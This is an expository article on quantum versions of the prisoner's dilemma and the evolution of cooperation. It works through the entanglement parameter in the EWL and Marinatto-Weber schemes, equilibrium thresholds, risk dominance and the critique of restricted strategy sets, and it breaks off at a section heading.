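# Quantum games as models of the evolution of cooperation: the entanglement parameter, its classical limit and its empirical content

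## Social dilemmas, evolving populations and the quantum ideas needed

Quantum game theory studies games in which players move by acting on quantum objects, such as the spin of a particle, instead of simply picking an option. Physicists began it at the end of the 1990s and have often applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of two people who would both gain from cooperating but who each have a reason not to. Eisert, Wilkens and Lewenstein's *Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies* (1999) became the model for later work. It showed that two players with suitable quantum moves can reach the cooperative outcome and then have no reason to leave it. An adjustable number, γ, sets how strongly the players' quantum objects are linked before anyone moves. Physicists call this link entanglement.

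Later papers have put γ into models of evolving populations, and some have fitted it to people's behaviour in experiments. In these papers γ no longer describes laboratory equipment, and it is much less clear what it does describe.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. In the two-player version, the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Four payoffs define the game: the temptation T for defecting against a cooperator, the reward R for mutual cooperation, the punishment P for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Eisert and his co-authors took the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 from earlier work on the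 evolution of cooperation. The entries below are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the dominant move, meaning that it is better whatever the other player does. Both players can work this out, so they both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Many authors also require that R exceed the average of T and S (here 3 against 2.5), so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

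Biologists often prefer a version with only two parameters, the donation game, in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and a defector does neither. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) uses this as its standard payoff table. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player b − c = 2, a lone cooperator gets −c = −1, a lone defector gets b = 3, and mutual defection gives each player 0.

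The two games differ in one respect that matters when comparing results across papers. In the donation game, a defector saves c whatever the partner does. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator but only 1 by defecting on a defector. No choice of b and c can reproduce these unequal gains, because the donation game always has T + S = R + P, whereas 5 + 0 is not 3 + 1. A threshold in terms of b/c must therefore be recalculated for the other game.

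Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If one player switches to cooperation while the other still defects, the switching player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection while the other still cooperates raises their payoff from 3 to 5.

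### What evolution adds

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members need not reason about their choices. The payoff is reproductive success or, for culture, the rate at which other people take up a behaviour. Individuals inherit or copy a strategy, and the interesting question is whether a rare mutant can spread.

Nash equilibrium is too weak a condition to ensure that a population resists invasion by a different strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example with two strategies, S₁ and S₂, in which two S₁ players earn 2 each and every other pairing earns 1 each. A population of S₂ players is at a Nash equilibrium, because a single deviant still earns 1. But deviants do no worse than the rest of the population, and as soon as two of them meet they earn 2 each and begin to take over.

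In the 1970s the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price closed this gap with the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Write π(σ | μ) for the payoff of strategy σ against strategy μ. Then σ is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy μ:

1. π(σ | σ) ≥ π(μ | σ).
2. If those two payoffs are equal, then π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

While mutants are rare, nearly all encounters are with the incumbent strategy, so the first condition matters most. The second breaks ties by comparing how each strategy does against mutants. S₂ ties on the first condition and fails the second, because it earns 1 against mutants while mutants earn 2 against each other. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma satisfies the first condition strictly, because a mutant that cooperates with probability q > 0 earns 1 − q against defectors, less than the 1 that defectors earn against each other.

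An ESS describes an end point. For the path towards it, Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the equation that nearly all later work uses, now known as the replicator equation. Suppose the users of strategy i make up a share xᵢ of the population and multiply at a rate equal to their payoff fᵢ. The whole population then grows at the average rate f̄, and the share changes at the difference:

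dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

A strategy that earns more than the average gains ground, and one that earns less loses it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's version also divides by average fitness, which alters the speed and not the direction.)

Now take a large, well-mixed population, one in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, and let x be the share of cooperators. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 a cooperator earns 3x on average. A defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The defector's lead is 1 + x, which is positive whatever x is, and the replicator equation becomes

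dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

The right-hand side is negative for every mixed population. Starting from 99% cooperators, the equation gives this course:

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 93% | 2.80 | 4.73 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 69% | 2.07 | 3.75 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.99 | 2.32 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.38 | 1.51 | 1.37 |
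| 5 | 5% | 0.14 | 1.19 | 1.14 |

The average payoff keeps falling. Defectors earn more than cooperators at every step, but they end up with less than a quarter of what the first defectors earned. Cooperators also disappear in the donation game, but more slowly, because the defector's lead is only c = 1 throughout. From the same start, cooperators still make up 40% of the population at time 5 and about 3% at time 8.

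Taylor and Jonker also showed that, under a mild technical condition, every ESS is a stable resting point of the replicator equation. The converse holds with two strategies but fails with three, and they gave an example of a population that returns after a disturbance to a resting point that is not an ESS. Quantum games usually offer more than two strategies, so a stable point reported for one may not be an ESS.

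### Classical routes to cooperation

Cooperation is nonetheless common in nature, and biologists have several non-quantum explanations for it. Each relaxes an assumption of the calculation above, in which unrelated individuals met once and at random.

Suppose first that the same two individuals may meet again, with probability w after each round. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, can then resist invasion by defectors if w is high enough. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round over an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. The defector therefore does worse when 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3. For any b and c, the condition is w > c/b. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 the threshold rises to 2/3, because the most successful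 mutant then alternates between defecting and cooperating.

Kinship can favor cooperation even between individuals who meet only once. Under W. D. Hamilton's rule, as stated in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, a gene for cooperation spreads when c < b × r, or equivalently b/c > 1/r. The relatedness r is the probability that a gene sampled from the cooperator is identical by descent to the one at the same place in the recipient's genome. If b/c = 3, r must be above 1/3, so the rule is met for full siblings (r = 1/2) but not for first cousins (r = 1/8).

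One way to see why is to add r times the partner's payoff to one's own. For siblings, the donation game then gives a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 for defecting on a cooperator, 0.5 for cooperating with a defector and 0 for mutual defection. Cooperation is now the dominant move because r has changed the payoffs, and γ will act in a similar way.

Finally, individuals may interact only with a few fixed neighbours, so that cooperators form clusters and mostly help each other. In a range of network models, cooperation can spread only if the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, exceeds the number of neighbours, k. At b/c = 3, cooperation can spread on a ring, where everybody has two neighbours, but not on a square grid, where everybody has four.

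A field worker could measure the quantity behind each of the three explanations without looking at who cooperates, by recording how often the same pair meets again, reading relatedness from a family tree or DNA, or counting neighbours. However, a formula can fit the data even when the process assumed in deriving it is absent. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) noted in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* that experiments with people seem to confirm the network rule but not its underlying assumption that people imitate their more successful neighbours.

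### Qubits, unitary operations and entanglement

An ordinary bit is in one of two states, which for present purposes can be C and D. Someone unsure which it is can write down two probabilities that add up to 1. A qubit is a quantum system with the same two possible readings, but two complex numbers, called amplitudes, describe its state. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, stresses how close the two descriptions are. The standard notation for a qubit's state is

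a|C⟩ + b|D⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1

where |C⟩ and |D⟩ are just labels for the two definite states. The squared modulus |a|² of a complex number a = u + iv is u² + v². Anyone who measures the qubit sees C with probability |a|² and D with probability |b|², and the qubit is afterwards in the state that the measurement found. Amplitudes of (1 + 2i)/3 and −2/3, for example, give C with probability 5/9 and D with probability 4/9.

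We need a qubit's amplitudes, not just its probabilities, because the operations permitted before measurement act on the amplitudes. These operations are unitary, which means they change the amplitudes linearly and reversibly and keep their squared moduli summing to 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex, so, unlike probabilities, they can cancel.

For example, the Hadamard operation turns |C⟩ into (|C⟩ + |D⟩)/√2 and |D⟩ into (|C⟩ − |D⟩)/√2. Applying it once to a qubit in state |C⟩ and then measuring gives C or D with equal probability, like tossing a fair coin. A second toss of the coin would leave both outcomes equally likely, but applying the Hadamard operation twice before measuring gives C every time, because the two contributions to D have amplitudes +½ and −½ and cancel.

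*An introduction to quantum game theory* (Flitney and Abbott, 2002) describes a game that David Meyer devised. Alice sets a coin to heads, Bob may act on it, Alice may flip it or leave it, and Bob acts again, all without looking. If the coin is a qubit and Bob applies the Hadamard operation on both his turns, it always shows heads and Bob wins, because he has moves that Alice lacks. His first move puts the coin in an equal combination of heads and tails, which Alice's flip leaves unchanged.

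In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the same trick achieves nothing. When each player has one move and acts on a separate, unconnected qubit, Flitney and Abbott point out, a quantum combination of C and D gives the same results as choosing between them at random. To get anything new, the physicists had to entangle the players' qubits. The state that Eisert and colleagues used is

cos(γ/2)|CC⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|DD⟩

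where the first letter refers to one player's qubit and the second to the other's, and γ runs from 0 to π/2. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for CC, CD, DC and DD, and here the middle two are zero. Measured at once, the pair reads CC with probability cos²(γ/2) and DD with probability sin²(γ/2). At γ = 0 it always reads CC. At γ = π/4 the probabilities are about 85% and 15%, and at γ = π/2 they are equal.

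If the qubits were independent, each joint amplitude would be the product of one amplitude from each qubit, so the product of the CC and DD amplitudes would equal the product of the CD and DC amplitudes. In this state the first product is (i/2) sin γ and the second is 0. They are equal only at γ = 0, so the qubits are entangled for every other γ in the range. A common measure of entanglement is twice the magnitude of the difference between the two products, which here is sin γ.

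Matching readings alone are nothing remarkable, since two sealed envelopes with the same letter inside would match as well. The difference shows when the players act before measuring. Take γ = π/2. Let one player multiply the D amplitude of her own qubit by i, and then let both players apply the Hadamard operation. Their readings now always disagree. If she multiplies by −i instead, they always agree. Qubits that had secretly been both C or both D from the start would give all four combinations equally often in either case. (That rules out one classical picture only; ruling out every shared classical cause takes a more careful experiment, known as a Bell test.)

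None of this lets the players send each other messages. Each still sees C half the time, whatever the other does. As Watrous explains, the probabilities for one system cannot depend on whether somebody has measured the other, or signals could travel faster than light. The Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein (EWL) scheme, however, undoes the entangling operation on both qubits together before anyone measures them, so this guarantee does not cover its measurement results.

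### Questions to put to a quantum model

Hamilton's r is a useful standard for judging any new parameter in a model of cooperation. It has a precise meaning, as the share of the partner's payoff that is added to one's own. Setting r to zero gives the plain donation game, in which defection dominates. We can also calculate its value from a family tree before observing any cooperation.

In the model of Eisert and colleagues, the ordinary dilemma returns when the entanglement parameter γ is zero. It also returns at full entanglement if both players keep to ordinary moves, so its return at γ = 0 does not by itself show that γ causes cooperation.

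In a laboratory, a physicist can prepare two qubits with a chosen value of γ and check it. *Quantum Game Theory and Open Access Publishing* models researchers deciding where to publish. There, γ is the "scientists' entanglement", and the model gives the ordinary equilibrium when γ is zero. Researchers choosing a journal are not handling qubits, so measuring their γ would require some fact about them other than the publishing choices that the model is meant to explain.

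## Turning the prisoner's dilemma into a quantum game

The EWL scheme of Eisert and colleagues turns one round of the prisoner's dilemma into a short procedure on two qubits. Alice and Bob are the players, and a referee runs the equipment:

1. The referee puts both qubits in the state |C⟩ and applies an entangling gate, J, to the pair. This produces the state cos(γ/2)|CC⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|DD⟩.
2. Alice takes one qubit and Bob the other. Each makes a move by applying an operation to their own qubit, U_A for Alice and U_B for Bob.
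3. They hand the qubits back, and the referee applies the inverse gate J†, which exactly reverses J.
4. The referee measures both qubits, reads C or D for each player, and pays out from the ordinary table.

In symbols, the state just before measurement is J†(U_A ⊗ U_B)J|CC⟩, read from right to left. The sign ⊗ means that the operation on its left acts on Alice's qubit and the one on its right acts on Bob's. Measurement results are random, so the players can only compare expected payoffs. Alice's is

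R·p(CC) + S·p(CD) + T·p(DC) + P·p(DD)

where p(CD) is the probability that her qubit reads C and Bob's reads D. For Bob, S and T change places. Eisert and colleagues assume that both players know the equipment perfectly, so γ is the public setting of a machine, and the referee chooses it before anyone moves.

The moves come from a family with two angles, U(θ, φ), which acts on a qubit as follows:

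U|C⟩ = e^(iφ) cos(θ/2)|C⟩ − sin(θ/2)|D⟩

U|D⟩ = sin(θ/2)|C⟩ + e^(−iφ) cos(θ/2)|D⟩

The angle θ runs from 0 to π and controls how far the move turns C into D. The angle φ runs from 0 to π/2 and changes only the phases of the amplitudes. Cooperation is U(0, 0), which leaves the qubit unchanged. Defection is U(π, 0), which turns |C⟩ into −|D⟩ and |D⟩ into |C⟩. The new move, Q, is U(0, π/2), which multiplies the C amplitude by i and the D amplitude by −i. If Alice applied Q to a qubit and measured it immediately, the probabilities of finding C or D would be the same as if she had done nothing. Many one-qubit operations lie outside this family, and, according to *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, Q is no longer an equilibrium move if the players may use all of them.

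### Keeping the ordinary game inside the new one

To make sure that players who stick to C and D get the ordinary payoffs at every γ, Eisert and colleagues required J to commute with D⊗D, D⊗C and C⊗D, which means that the order in which the gate and the moves act makes no difference. The reason is a short calculation. If J commutes with a pair of moves, J can slide past them and meet its own inverse:

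J†(D ⊗ C)J|CC⟩ = (D ⊗ C)J†J|CC⟩ = (D ⊗ C)|CC⟩

The two gates cancel, and the referee reads D for Alice and C for Bob with certainty.

The gate that they chose is J = exp(iγ D⊗D/2). (The published paper has a minus sign in the exponent, which makes no difference to the payoffs of C, D and Q.) Applying D⊗D twice changes nothing, so the exponential reduces to two terms:

J = cos(γ/2) + i sin(γ/2) D⊗D

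J contains only D⊗D and plain numbers, so it commutes with D and with C, which is the identity operation. It therefore also commutes with every move U(θ, 0), since each is a combination of C and D. When both players use such moves, each cooperates with probability cos²(θ/2) for their own θ, as if tossing a biased coin, and their results are independent. *General quantum two-players games, their gate operators and Nash equilibria* (2015) applies the same requirement to bigger games, using group theory to find the general form of J for two players with any number N of ordinary options, assuming those options remain among the quantum moves.

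Without the inverse gate, the cancellation would fail, and two players who both cooperated would sometimes read DD.

### Q against D in full

Suppose Alice plays Q and Bob plays D. They start from cos(γ/2)|CC⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|DD⟩. Alice's move contributes a factor i to the C part and −i to the D part, while Bob's turns his C into −D and his D into C. So |CC⟩ becomes −i|CD⟩, |DD⟩ becomes −i|DC⟩, and the state after both moves is

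−i cos(γ/2)|CD⟩ + sin(γ/2)|DC⟩

The inverse gate, cos(γ/2) − i sin(γ/2) D⊗D, now mixes these two components. It turns |CD⟩ into cos(γ/2)|CD⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|DC⟩, and |DC⟩ into cos(γ/2)|DC⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|CD⟩. Each final amplitude therefore has two contributions:

- for CD: −i cos²(γ/2) + i sin²(γ/2) = −i cos γ
- for DC: cos(γ/2) sin(γ/2) + cos(γ/2) sin(γ/2) = sin γ

The referee measures CD with probability cos²γ and DC with probability sin²γ. If the result is CD, Alice has cooperated with a defector and gets S. If it is DC, she has defected against a cooperator and gets T.

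If Alice had played C, the two contributions to DC would have been −i cos(γ/2) sin(γ/2) and +i cos(γ/2) sin(γ/2), which cancel. The only effect of playing Q instead is a phase change that makes them reinforce each other.

The same procedure for the other pairs gives the payoffs of the player who chooses the row:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | R | S | R cos²γ + P sin²γ |
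| D | T | P | T cos²γ + S sin²γ |
| Q | R cos²γ + P sin²γ | S cos²γ + T sin²γ | R |

In the table, Q acts like C when it meets C or D, except that both players' readings are reversed with probability sin²γ. When Q meets Q, both players always read C. For these three moves, then, γ matters only through this flip probability.

At γ = 0 there are no reversals, and Q is the same as C. At full entanglement a reversal is certain. A defector who meets a Q player then gets 0, while the Q player gets 5. When a cooperator meets a Q player, both read D and get 1. Calling Q "quantum cooperation" can mislead, because Q players reliably cooperate only with each other.

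### Where the equilibria change

Take mutual defection first. A player who switches from D to Q earns S cos²γ + T sin²γ instead of P. Writing cos²γ as 1 − sin²γ turns this into S + (T − S) sin²γ, which exceeds P when

sin²γ > (P − S)/(T − S)

Now suppose that both play Q. A player who switches to D earns T − (T − S) sin²γ instead of R, and gains nothing from the change when

sin²γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S)

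With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first threshold is 1/5 (γ ≈ 0.464) and the second is 2/5 (γ ≈ 0.685).

None of the other moves available to the players breaks these equilibria. Against either D or Q, the move U(θ, φ) earns a weighted average of what C, D and Q earn, with weights cos²(θ/2) cos²φ, sin²(θ/2) and cos²(θ/2) sin²φ. This average cannot exceed the highest of the three payoffs, so checking C, D and Q is enough.

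The equilibria for the standard payoffs at four settings are:

| sin²γ | γ | Q against D earns | D against Q earns | Equilibrium | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 4.5 | both play D | 1 each |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.5 | 3.5 | one plays D, the other Q | 3.5 and 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 2.5 | 2.5 | both play Q | 3 each |
| 1 | 1.57 | 5 | 0 | both play Q | 3 each |

Eisert and colleagues had already found the value 0.464 when they asked how much Alice can guarantee herself in a different contest, where she may use quantum moves and Bob only C and D. Below γ ≈ 0.464 her best choice is to defect, which guarantees her 1. Above it she should switch to Q. The threshold is the same because both contests depend on whether Q earns more than D against a defector. At full entanglement she does better still with the move they named the "miracle move", U(π/2, π/2), which earns her at least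 3 against any ordinary move and leaves Bob with at most 1/2.

Du, Li and colleagues, in *Experimental realization of quantum games on a quantum computer*, worked out both thresholds for the standard payoffs and then ran the game on the spins of two hydrogen nuclei in cytosine molecules. They set γ by letting the two spins interact for a chosen time, about 70 milliseconds for full entanglement. At each of 19 evenly spaced values from 0 to π/2, they applied the equilibrium moves that the theory predicted and found payoffs within 8% of the theory. The experiment therefore confirms how the payoffs depend on γ, but it gives no evidence that people or other organisms would settle on Q, because no player chose a move.

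The order of the thresholds depends on the payoffs. Du, Li and colleagues, in *Phase-transition-like Behavior of Quantum Games*, treated any T, R, P and S and found three cases:

- If T + S is larger than R + P, as with 5, 3, 1, 0, mutual D stops being an equilibrium before mutual Q becomes one, and there is a gap.
- If the two sums are equal, the thresholds coincide.
- If R + P is larger, both mutual D and mutual Q are equilibria over a range of γ.

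They also noted that in a true prisoner's dilemma both thresholds lie strictly between 0 and π/2. Some nonzero entanglement is therefore always too weak to change the outcome, and mutual Q always becomes an equilibrium before entanglement reaches its maximum.

The donation game has a single threshold, sin²γ = c/(b + c), which for b = 3 and c = 1 is 1/4, at γ ≈ 0.524. Whether the other player uses D or Q, a player gains by choosing Q over D when b sin²γ > c cos²γ, or equivalently when tan²γ > c/b. This is Hamilton's rule with tan²γ in place of relatedness, r. The match is only formal, since r cannot exceed 1, whereas tan²γ grows without limit as γ approaches π/2.

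### Medium entanglement and risk dominance

Between the two thresholds of the standard game, the best reply to D is Q and the best reply to Q is D, so in each of the two equilibria one player defects and the other plays Q. At sin²γ = 0.3, the defector gets 3.5 and the other player gets 1.5. As in the game of chicken, each player prefers the equilibrium that favours them, and they cannot communicate. Du and colleagues expected both to be tempted into D, which would return them to 1 each.

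*Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (Elgazzar, 2024) applies risk dominance, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's standard criterion for choosing among several equilibria. The criterion multiplies the losses the two players would each suffer by abandoning an equilibrium alone, and favors the equilibrium with the larger product. At sin²γ = 0.3, the defecting player's payoff would fall from 3.5 to 3 by switching to Q, and the Q player's from 1.5 to 1 by switching to D, so the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The opposite equilibrium has the same product because the game is symmetric, so risk dominance favors neither.

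When the products tie, the criterion selects the mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. With the standard payoffs, each plays Q with probability

5 sin²γ − 1

and D otherwise. The probability rises from 0 at the first threshold to 1 at the second. (Elgazzar's players use quantum operations intermediate between D and Q, but these produce the same probabilities as a private coin toss between the two.) So where the original analysis has a gap, risk dominance gives a smooth increase in cooperation as γ rises.

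It is less clear that risk has much to do with it. In any symmetric game the two unequal equilibria must tie, so the rule for ties makes the selection, and any other argument for treating the players equally would select the same point. The players may also regret it. The unequal equilibria always pay the pair T + S = 5 in total, whereas at sin²γ = 0.3 the mixed one pays them 2.25 each, or 4.5. The mixed equilibrium overtakes only when sin²γ passes about 0.33. (Elgazzar's formula for this crossover gives about 0.28, but at that value the pair earn only 4 from the mixed equilibrium.)

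The criterion is more useful in games where mutual D and mutual Q are both equilibria. With T, R, P, S equal to 4, 3, 2, 0, mutual Q becomes an equilibrium at sin²γ = 1/4 and mutual D remains one until 1/2. A player who alone abandons mutual Q loses 4 sin²γ − 1, and one who alone abandons mutual D loses 2 − 4 sin²γ. These losses are equal at sin²γ = 3/8, halfway between the thresholds. Mutual D is risk-dominant below that point and mutual Q is risk-dominant above it. Elgazzar concludes that entanglement controls the choice completely, whatever the strength of the dilemma. That is too strong, because the payoffs determine the two thresholds and therefore the halfway point.

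### Leaving out the inverse gate

Anyone quantising a game has to decide whether to undo the entanglement before measurement. An earlier version of the 1999 paper acknowledged at the end that there is no unique way to quantise a game, and that the final step need not reverse the initial entangling step. Marinatto and Weber, in *A Quantum Approach To Static Games Of Complete Information*, do not reverse it. Their players share an entangled pair of qubits, each player flips their qubit or leaves it alone with probabilities they choose, and the referee measures the result directly. Benjamin, in *Comment on: "A quantum approach to static games of complete information"*, identified the missing inverse gate as the only fundamental difference from the EWL scheme. He also called limiting players to these two operations "a severe restriction" on what quantum mechanics allows.

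Marinatto and Weber studied a different game, the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Suppose instead that the players of the standard prisoner's dilemma use their scheme with the starting state cos(γ/2)|CC⟩ + i sin(γ/2)|DD⟩. Let m = sin²(γ/2), the probability of reading DD if nobody does anything. Then the payoffs to the row player are:

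| | Other keeps | Other flips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 − 2m | 5m |
| Flip | 5 − 5m | 1 + 2m |

These are the payoffs of a lottery. With probability 1 − m the players are in the ordinary game, where keeping means cooperating and flipping means defecting. With probability m the meanings are reversed. The players don't know which case they are in. Frąckiewicz (2013), in *A comment on the generalization of the Marinatto-Weber quantum game scheme*, gave this reading for m = 1/2, where the players are equally likely to face the ordinary game or the one with rows and columns swapped. It holds for other values of m too, because the payoffs depend only on the squared moduli of the two starting amplitudes. The phase between them, which Q exploits in the EWL scheme, has no effect, so a referee could run the same game with a biased coin.

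The consequences for cooperation also differ. Flipping remains the dominant move until m = 1/3 (γ ≈ 1.23). From there up to γ = π/2, one player keeps and the other flips in equilibrium. Both players keeping would be an equilibrium only from m = 2/3, but m never exceeds 1/2 in this range. In the donation game, flipping stays dominant until γ = π/2, where every combination of moves gives the same payoff. The same value of γ can therefore allow an escape from the dilemma in one scheme but not in the other, so an estimate of γ means little unless its author also names the scheme.

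Marinatto and Weber claimed that the battle of the sexes has a unique solution when the game starts in an equal superposition. The final state is the same whether both players keep their qubits unchanged or both flip them, and the two players receive equal payoffs. Benjamin replied that each player must still guess whether the other will keep or flip, and that a mismatch gives the worst result. The quantum version removes the players' conflict of interest but not their coordination problem.

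*A new model for quantum games based on the Marinatto-Weber approach* (2014) points out that Marinatto and Weber's scheme can change the game even without entanglement. Frąckiewicz requires any quantum scheme to be able to reproduce the ordinary game, and this one does so if each qubit starts in either |C⟩ or |D⟩. But if, for example, each qubit starts separately in (|C⟩ + |D⟩)/√2, which is also an unentangled state, a flip has no effect, all four results are equally likely, and each player gets 2.25 whatever either player does.

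*Generalized Quantization Scheme for Two-Person Non-Zero-Sum Games* presents a scheme that includes both of these as special cases. It has an angle γ for the entangling gate and a separate angle δ for the disentangling gate. Setting δ = γ gives the EWL scheme. Setting δ = 0 and letting players only keep or flip their qubits gives Marinatto and Weber's. If the gates have the EWL form and the angles differ, two players who use only C and D both get reversed readings with probability sin²((γ − δ)/2). A laboratory that aims for δ = γ but sets δ wrong by 0.1 radians would therefore reverse both readings in about one in 400 such games.

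### Deriving the entangling step from a physical interaction

In the EWL scheme, J is a mathematical choice that satisfies the commutation conditions. *Emergence of Strategic Equilibria from Transverse Field Ising Hamiltonian Dynamics* (Thomas and Balakrishnan, 2026) instead derives the entangling gate from a physical system, the transverse-field Ising model. This is a standard model of magnets in which neighbouring spins tend to line up along one axis while an external field pulls them along another. Two spins evolve under both influences for a time t, and the resulting operation serves as the gate. The product gt, where g is the coupling strength, takes the place of γ. At gt = 0 the gate has no entangling power, and at gt = π/2 it can turn suitable unentangled states into maximally entangled ones.

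They present this as an advance on schemes with a fixed entangling gate, but the gate in the 1999 paper was already adjustable, and Du and colleagues had controlled γ in their experiment through the duration of a spin interaction. The newer proposal does tie the parameter to a specific model of interacting spins, whose coupling and field a physicist could measure before the game. Its formula applies only at t = π/√(g² + 4h²), where h is the strength of the field, so an experimenter who wants a particular gt must tune the field, not just wait longer.

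In Thomas and Balakrishnan's game, players cooperate by applying the identity and defect by applying a flip. Mutual cooperation gives each player the usual 3 and mutual defection the usual 1, but a cooperator who meets a defector gets S cos²(gt) + T sin²(gt). This is Q's payoff against D in the EWL scheme, with gt in place of γ, and the defector's payoff matches in the same way, so the thresholds must also be the same, 0.464 and 0.685. Thomas and Balakrishnan calculated the game at gt = 0, π/4 and π/2 and found that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at the last two. They linked the change to the range from π/4 ≈ 0.785 upwards, where the gate can produce maximal entanglement. By their own payoff formula, however, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at 0.685, before the gate reaches that range.

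Thomas and Balakrishnan's scheme resembles EWL, but it changes the payoffs of C and D themselves as soon as gt is above zero. In the EWL scheme, C and D keep their ordinary payoffs at every γ, and players escape the dilemma only by adopting a new move. Thomas and Balakrishnan write that the transition occurs without any change to the payoff matrix or the available strategies. This is true of the table the referee uses to assign payoffs, but a defector who meets a cooperator now gets the cooperator's payoff with probability sin²(gt), which changes the rules the players face.

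The players also share no entanglement when they move. The gate in the payoff calculation leaves |CC⟩ as it is, apart from an overall phase, and mixes only |CD⟩ with |DC⟩. Since the game starts in |CC⟩, the qubits are still unentangled when Alice and Bob receive them. (Thomas and Balakrishnan calculate how much entanglement the gate creates, but for a different starting state, an equal combination of all four basis states.) The gate affects payoffs only through its inverse, applied after the moves, which swaps the two readings with probability sin²(gt) when one player has cooperated and the other has defected. A referee who tossed a biased coin to decide whether to exchange the two players' payoffs would produce the same equilibria.

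## Choosing which moves the players may make

Specifying an operation on one qubit takes three angles, ignoring an overall phase that never affects a measurement. Eisert and colleagues let their players vary two of them and stated that this was sufficient. Benjamin and Hayden disagreed in *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, because mutual Q stops being an equilibrium when the players may vary all three.

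One of the missing operations is enough to show why. This move, E, acts on a qubit as follows:

E|C⟩ = i|D⟩

E|D⟩ = i|C⟩

Like D, the move E turns C into D and D into C, and measuring the qubit straight afterwards would not reveal which one a player had used. They differ only in phase, since D gives its two results opposite signs and E gives them the same sign. A player who applies D and then Q has applied E. Benjamin and Hayden made this a general objection to the two-angle set, which is not closed under composition because two permitted moves in succession can equal a forbidden one.

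### The table for four moves

The payoffs of C, D, Q and E against each other depend on whether each move commutes with D, because the only operation in the gate J is D⊗D. C and D commute with D, but Q and E anticommute with D, meaning that swapping the order multiplies the result by −1. For example, D followed by Q gives E, while Q followed by D gives −E.

Suppose Alice plays A and Bob plays B, where both moves come from C and D or both come from Q and E. Moving A⊗B past D⊗D then produces either no sign change or two that cancel, so A⊗B also commutes with J. The two gates therefore cancel, as they did for C and D, and the players get the result they would have got without entanglement. In this case Q has the same effect as C, and E has the same effect as D.

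If the moves are of different kinds, one minus sign survives. Sliding A⊗B past J turns J into its inverse, and the final state is

J†J†(A ⊗ B)|CC⟩ = (cos γ − i sin γ D⊗D)(A ⊗ B)|CC⟩

The first term is the ordinary result, which therefore has probability cos²γ. In the second, D⊗D reverses both players' readings, with probability sin²γ. The payoffs to the row player are:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays Q | Other plays E |
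|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | R | S | R cos²γ + P sin²γ | S cos²γ + T sin²γ |
| D | T | P | T cos²γ + S sin²γ | P cos²γ + R sin²γ |
| Q | R cos²γ + P sin²γ | S cos²γ + T sin²γ | R | S |
| E | T cos²γ + S sin²γ | P cos²γ + R sin²γ | T | P |

The four entries at the bottom right are the original prisoner's dilemma, with Q as cooperation and E as defection. They do not contain γ, so E earns T against Q whatever the entanglement. Because T is larger than R, mutual Q is never an equilibrium once the players have E. Entanglement protects a Q player from D but not from E.

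At full entanglement, with the standard payoffs, the table becomes:

| | C | D | Q | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The best reply to C is D, the best reply to D is Q, the best reply to Q is E, and the best reply to E is C. Each of these replies earns 5 and leaves the other player with 0. The best replies form a cycle, so no pair of the four moves is an equilibrium.

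Apart from the overall phase, every one-qubit operation is a combination of the four moves C, D, Q and E, with real coefficients whose squares add up to 1. Against any one of these moves, it earns the average of what the four earn against that move, weighted by the squares. A player facing one of the four, or a random choice among them, therefore cannot do better than the best of the four by using any other operation. So any equilibrium of the table, with or without randomising, is still an equilibrium when the players may use every one-qubit operation.

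### A perfect reply to every move

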